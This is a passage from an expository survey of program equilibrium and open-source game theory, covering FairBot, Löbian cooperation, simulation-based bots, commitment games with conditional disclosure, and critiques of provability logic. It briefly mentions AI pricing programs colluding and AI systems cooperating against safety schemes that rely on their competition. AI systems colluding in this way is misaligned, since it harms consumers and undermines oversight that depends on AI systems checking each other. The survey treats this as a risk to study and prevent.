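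The stag hunt is easier than the prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so players only need reassurance that the other will cooperate. The wrapper in the example would also support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would matter much more that agents couldn't bypass it. An agent that attested "cooperate" and then defected would get 3 instead of 4 in the stag hunt above, but 5 instead of 3 in the usual prisoner's dilemma.

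Ondras claims that all earlier commitment devices of this kind either assume that the players read each other's source code or exist only in theory. The mediators that Tewolde and colleagues gave to language models are a partial exception, since they worked without reading any code. Ondras adds a machine-checked guarantee, though for a different class of games.

The guarantee assumes that a trusted source, which Ondras calls an oracle, reports truthfully. He states this assumption in Lean and gives one example of an oracle that satisfies it and one that doesn't. A real system would need a way to make the assumption true, and Ondras only sketches how attested hardware and digital credentials might do this. He presents the wrapper as a candidate component for future AI systems, not as one already in use.

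## Influence on research programmes and the dispute over its worth

Researchers working on cooperation between AI systems have used Oesterheld's simulation method to prove new results, but the Löbian theorems have been used mostly to prove more about proof-based programs. Proving something new with an existing theorem or program is a stronger form of influence than only citing the theory of open-source games as a reason to study transparent agents.

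### The original aims

Barasz and colleagues presented their theorems as a contribution to the theory of rational choice. They thought the theorems supported some intuitions behind "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's name for the idea that two players who reason alike should cooperate. They also compared the game to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a very reliable predictor.

In Newcomb's problem, you face an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of your choice, you should take both boxes because the money is already in place. Under evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor did, you should take only the closed box. FairBot resembles the predictor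 because it cooperates only if it can prove that you will. Proposed alternatives to these two theories inspired the 2014 work.

MIRI, which hosted the workshop, was also interested in Löb's theorem because of the problem it poses for AI systems that modify themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the paper, had written a 2013 draft on such systems. A self-modifying system would ideally accept whatever its future versions prove, but Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from endorsing all of its own proofs in advance. The theorem that makes cooperation possible for FairBot was therefore an obstacle in this work.

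Barasz and colleagues claimed little practical use for their results. They saw no direct implications for people, whose ability to read each other is nothing like access to source code. Governments and corporations seemed more like the programs in their paper, but they didn't expect applying the results to them to be straightforward.

### From programs to institutions

In 2022, Critch and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI gave the theory a wider purpose by treating source code as a model of any institution's operating rules, such as a company's bylaws. They also wanted to understand automated systems whose interactions surprise their designers, as in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. They argued that researchers should study individual matches before equilibria, because it makes little sense to assume that designers are in equilibrium if they can't foresee how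 two programs will play each other.

Critch and colleagues connected the theorems to institutions through self-fulfilling prophecies. Two DupocBots cooperate because each verifies that the other will. Critch and colleagues compared this with research on teachers whose expectations affect their pupils, on international conflict and on currency crises. In such a crisis, investors who expect a currency to fall sell it, and their selling makes it fall. Economists typically model these events with repeated interaction, or assume an equilibrium without specifying how the players know each other's strategies. In the open-source setting, players know each other's strategies by reading the source code, and the prophecy can come true in a single round.

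So far this is only an analogy. Critch and colleagues don't model any particular crisis, and they quote the economist Paul Krugman's warning that it is very difficult to tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries made inevitable. Currency traders don't read each other's code, so the theorems don't apply to them directly.

### A place in cooperative AI

The field of cooperative AI studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early agenda by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, describes several ways to make cooperation stable. Players can link one game to later ones, change the payoffs from outside, or make conditional commitments binding. Research on program equilibrium also studies such commitments.

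*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a later research agenda, gives the theory its own section. It begins with an example of why it isn't enough to give each AI system nearly the right goals. Two agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus 4 if it alone chose the lower level or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. An agent can gain in the same way from any tie above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.

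Their example of reading code involves two charitable funds run by open-source AI systems. Each fund has $10,000 to give away. It values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If neither fund cares about the other's streets, the results are:

- If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units.
- If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000.
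- If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the funds might publish their code for ordinary reasons, such as donors' demands for transparency. Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that CliqueBot would help, because each fund's program may need code for its own causes. They present Löbian programs and ε-grounded FairBot as more robust alternatives, but the agenda only cites these results and proves nothing further from them.

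It does raise a new problem about simulation. In a trust game, a player who has just received money might be a simulation that the other player is running to see whether it would return any. If so, it should return enough to earn the other player's trust in the real game. To decide what to do, it needs to estimate the probability that it is being simulated, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the other player never simulates it and a 50% chance that the other player does so once. When the player is about to act, some philosophers would still put the chance that it is never simulated at one half. Others would say one third, because a player that is simulated faces the decision twice, once in the simulation and once in the real game.

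Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. Sellers' pricing programs might collude, and some proposals for AI safety rely on AI systems competing with each other. Research on when programs cooperate could therefore help people prevent unwanted cooperation.

The agenda acknowledges support from the Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures. In a talk also titled *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) said that his laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University studies "tragedies of algorithmic interaction" and how the differences between AI systems and people might help to avoid them. In 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues that lists commitment problems among its seven risk factors. The machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML have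 begun to accept work on the theory itself.

### Commitments that reveal private information

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London have built on the theory. In most of the games described so far, the players know each other's payoffs. But DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied players who have private information and can make its disclosure depend on the other players' commitments.

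In their main example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 2's army may be weak or strong, and country 1 believes it is probably weak. Suppose that the territory is worth 1, that war costs each side 0.1, and that a strong country 2 would win with probability 0.8:

1. A strong country 2 expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, so it rejects any smaller share.
2. Country 1 expects a weak opponent and offers much less. They go to war, from which country 1 can expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.
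3. Both would do better by giving country 2 a share of 0.75 and country 1 the remaining 0.25. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors.
4. The inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. If an attack there would cost country 2 another 0.3, the deal would leave it with only 0.45. It therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights.

A conditional commitment solves this. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to the agreed split and to not exploiting the weak point.

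In other games, allowing disclosure is often enough. If the strongest players prove their strength, silence suggests weakness, so the next strongest disclose too, and so on. Economists call this unraveling. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier workshop version, stresses that unraveling can fail. It fails in the war example because the inspection that proves country 2's strength also makes the country vulnerable.

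DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for these games. An equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player expects at least as much as they could secure while the others punished them. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges also requires that nobody has a reason to lie about their private information, because players can't verify what others tell them. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't need this condition because players can disclose their information verifiably.

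The devices in this theorem recognise each other exactly, as CliqueBots do. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extended ε-grounded FairBot into a program that can cooperate with differently written ones. It usually discloses its information and plays its part only if its simulations show the other programs doing the same. To keep the simulations from running forever, a shared random sequence occasionally makes all copies of the program stop simulating and cooperate.

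The result is an approximate equilibrium. If u is the highest payoff in the game, a player who switches programs can gain at most

u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1).

This is about 2% of u when ε is 0.01 and about 11% when ε is 0.05.

Sharing source code might expose the private information. One proposed remedy is a secure box in which copies of the agents inspect each other's full code. The copies report only what the agents' commitments allow, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current AI systems and human institutions lack the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem requires.

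The next table compares how four works use the two main branches of the theory.

| | Löbian cooperation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Critch and colleagues** | Use the bounded Löb theorem to prove their main results | Cite it as an alternative method |
| **Conitzer and Oesterheld** | Cite it as a remedy for CliqueBot's fragility | Present it as a simpler remedy |
| **DiGiovanni and Clifton** | Cite it as related work | Extend ε-grounded FairBot and prove a new theorem |
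| **Ahrenbach** | Contrasts it with his own logics | Doesn't cite it |

Critch had proved the bounded Löb theorem, so its use in 2022 shows that his research continued rather than that the idea had spread. The work of Duclaux and colleagues is better evidence of wider influence, although it also concerned open-source games. The research community is also small. For example, Barasz and colleagues thanked Critch for his comments in 2014, and Oesterheld found an important error in an earlier version of a proof by DiGiovanni and Clifton.

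### Value as clarification

Even if nobody ever runs a Löbian program, the theory clarifies when cooperation is compatible with self-interest. The opponent's program reads yours before it acts, so your choice of program affects what it does. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that ordinary game theory is therefore enough to analyse the choices of the people who submit the programs. You can have a reason to submit FairBot without accepting evidential decision theory or caring about the other player.

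CliqueBot had already established this much in the 1980s, and Löbian cooperation removed the need to agree on a text.

DiGiovanni and Clifton see such results as an upper limit on how well self-interested agents could cooperate. The limit can help to identify which ability is missing, even if, as a sceptic might object, no real system can approach it. In the war example, the countries can already disclose information, so better inspections alone wouldn't prevent the war. They need a way to make disclosure conditional.

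The theory is less useful for choosing among several good outcomes. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in other games, programs like FairBot turn the problem into one of coordination or bargaining without showing how to solve it. DiGiovanni and Clifton also warn that agents might fail to cooperate because they favour different fair outcomes.

### Whether agents will be able to verify each other

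Some researchers expect the theory to become useful as agents become more transparent. In support, Critch and colleagues argue that players can reach a Nash equilibrium in a single round only if each learns what the other will do, perhaps through discussion. Players who understand each other that well could often use the same openness to reveal binding commitments and reach a better outcome.

This argument is weak for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. You can predict from the payoffs alone that a self-interested opponent will defect, so you don't need to know how the opponent works. The argument is stronger for games with several equilibria, where the payoffs don't show which one the other player expects. Even then, a player might convincingly announce a plan without revealing the program behind it.

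DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that computer systems could become much better than people at making their inner workings legible. But they note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in a very large set of parameters. Two networks trained by different companies might be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. Ondras abandoned source code for much the same reason.

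One answer is to run the opponent instead of interpreting it, as ε-grounded FairBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe neural networks could also implement the program they propose, with learned strategies replacing its fixed decisions. They cite Hutter's experiments as a start, but Hutter's agents had only four parameters each. Running the opponent also requires access to the network that will play, which companies may refuse to give.

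Even with full access, somebody has to choose a cooperative program. Conitzer and Oesterheld object that program equilibrium leaves that choice to rational designers and doesn't explain how an agent should learn or reason. They would like a learning system to discover something like ε-grounded FairBot by itself. In the experiments they cite, however, standard learning algorithms end in mutual defection even in program games.

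### Whether provability logic describes a realistic reasoner

Provability is an unusual model of knowledge. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, starts from the principle that whatever someone knows is true. Standard logics of knowledge include this principle for every statement, but provability logic can't. Combining it with Löb's theorem produces a contradiction:

1. By the principle, an agent knows that "if I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
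2. Applied to knowledge, Löb's theorem says that anyone who knows "if I know A, then A" also knows A.
3. The agent therefore knows that 0 = 1. Since whatever it knows is true, 0 = 1.

Ahrenbach avoids this by giving up the rule that if you know something, you also know that you know it. Löb's theorem depends on the corresponding rule for provability, so the theorem no longer follows in his logics. He argues that these logics suit agents who deal with the outside world, whereas the agent in Critch's work is "firmly embedded in the world of mathematical knowledge". He regards the two approaches as complementary and leaves open whether agents using his logics would cooperate.

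His logics don't determine whether agents like FairBot cooperate with each other. If each of two agents cooperates exactly when it knows that the other will, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible, and Löb's theorem can no longer be used to rule out defection.

Payor's lemma still holds for belief in these logics, because its proof doesn't need the rule that Ahrenbach gives up. But a policy based on it would no longer be safe. Suppose an agent cooperates if it believes the statement "if we both believe that we will cooperate, then we will". Against DefectBot, it can work out that they won't both cooperate. Ahrenbach's logics also let it assume that its beliefs are consistent, so it can infer that it doesn't believe both will cooperate. This makes the statement's premise false and the statement true, so the agent cooperates and DefectBot exploits it. In Peano arithmetic,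 the agent would defect, because it couldn't prove that its own reasoning is consistent.

Critch and colleagues think a general reasoner would meet their theorem's conditions, and they deny that the results depend on the rigidity of logic. But even their probabilistic version of DupocBot searches for a formal proof, so the theorem about it doesn't cover an agent that expects cooperation only because its opponent has cooperated many times before.
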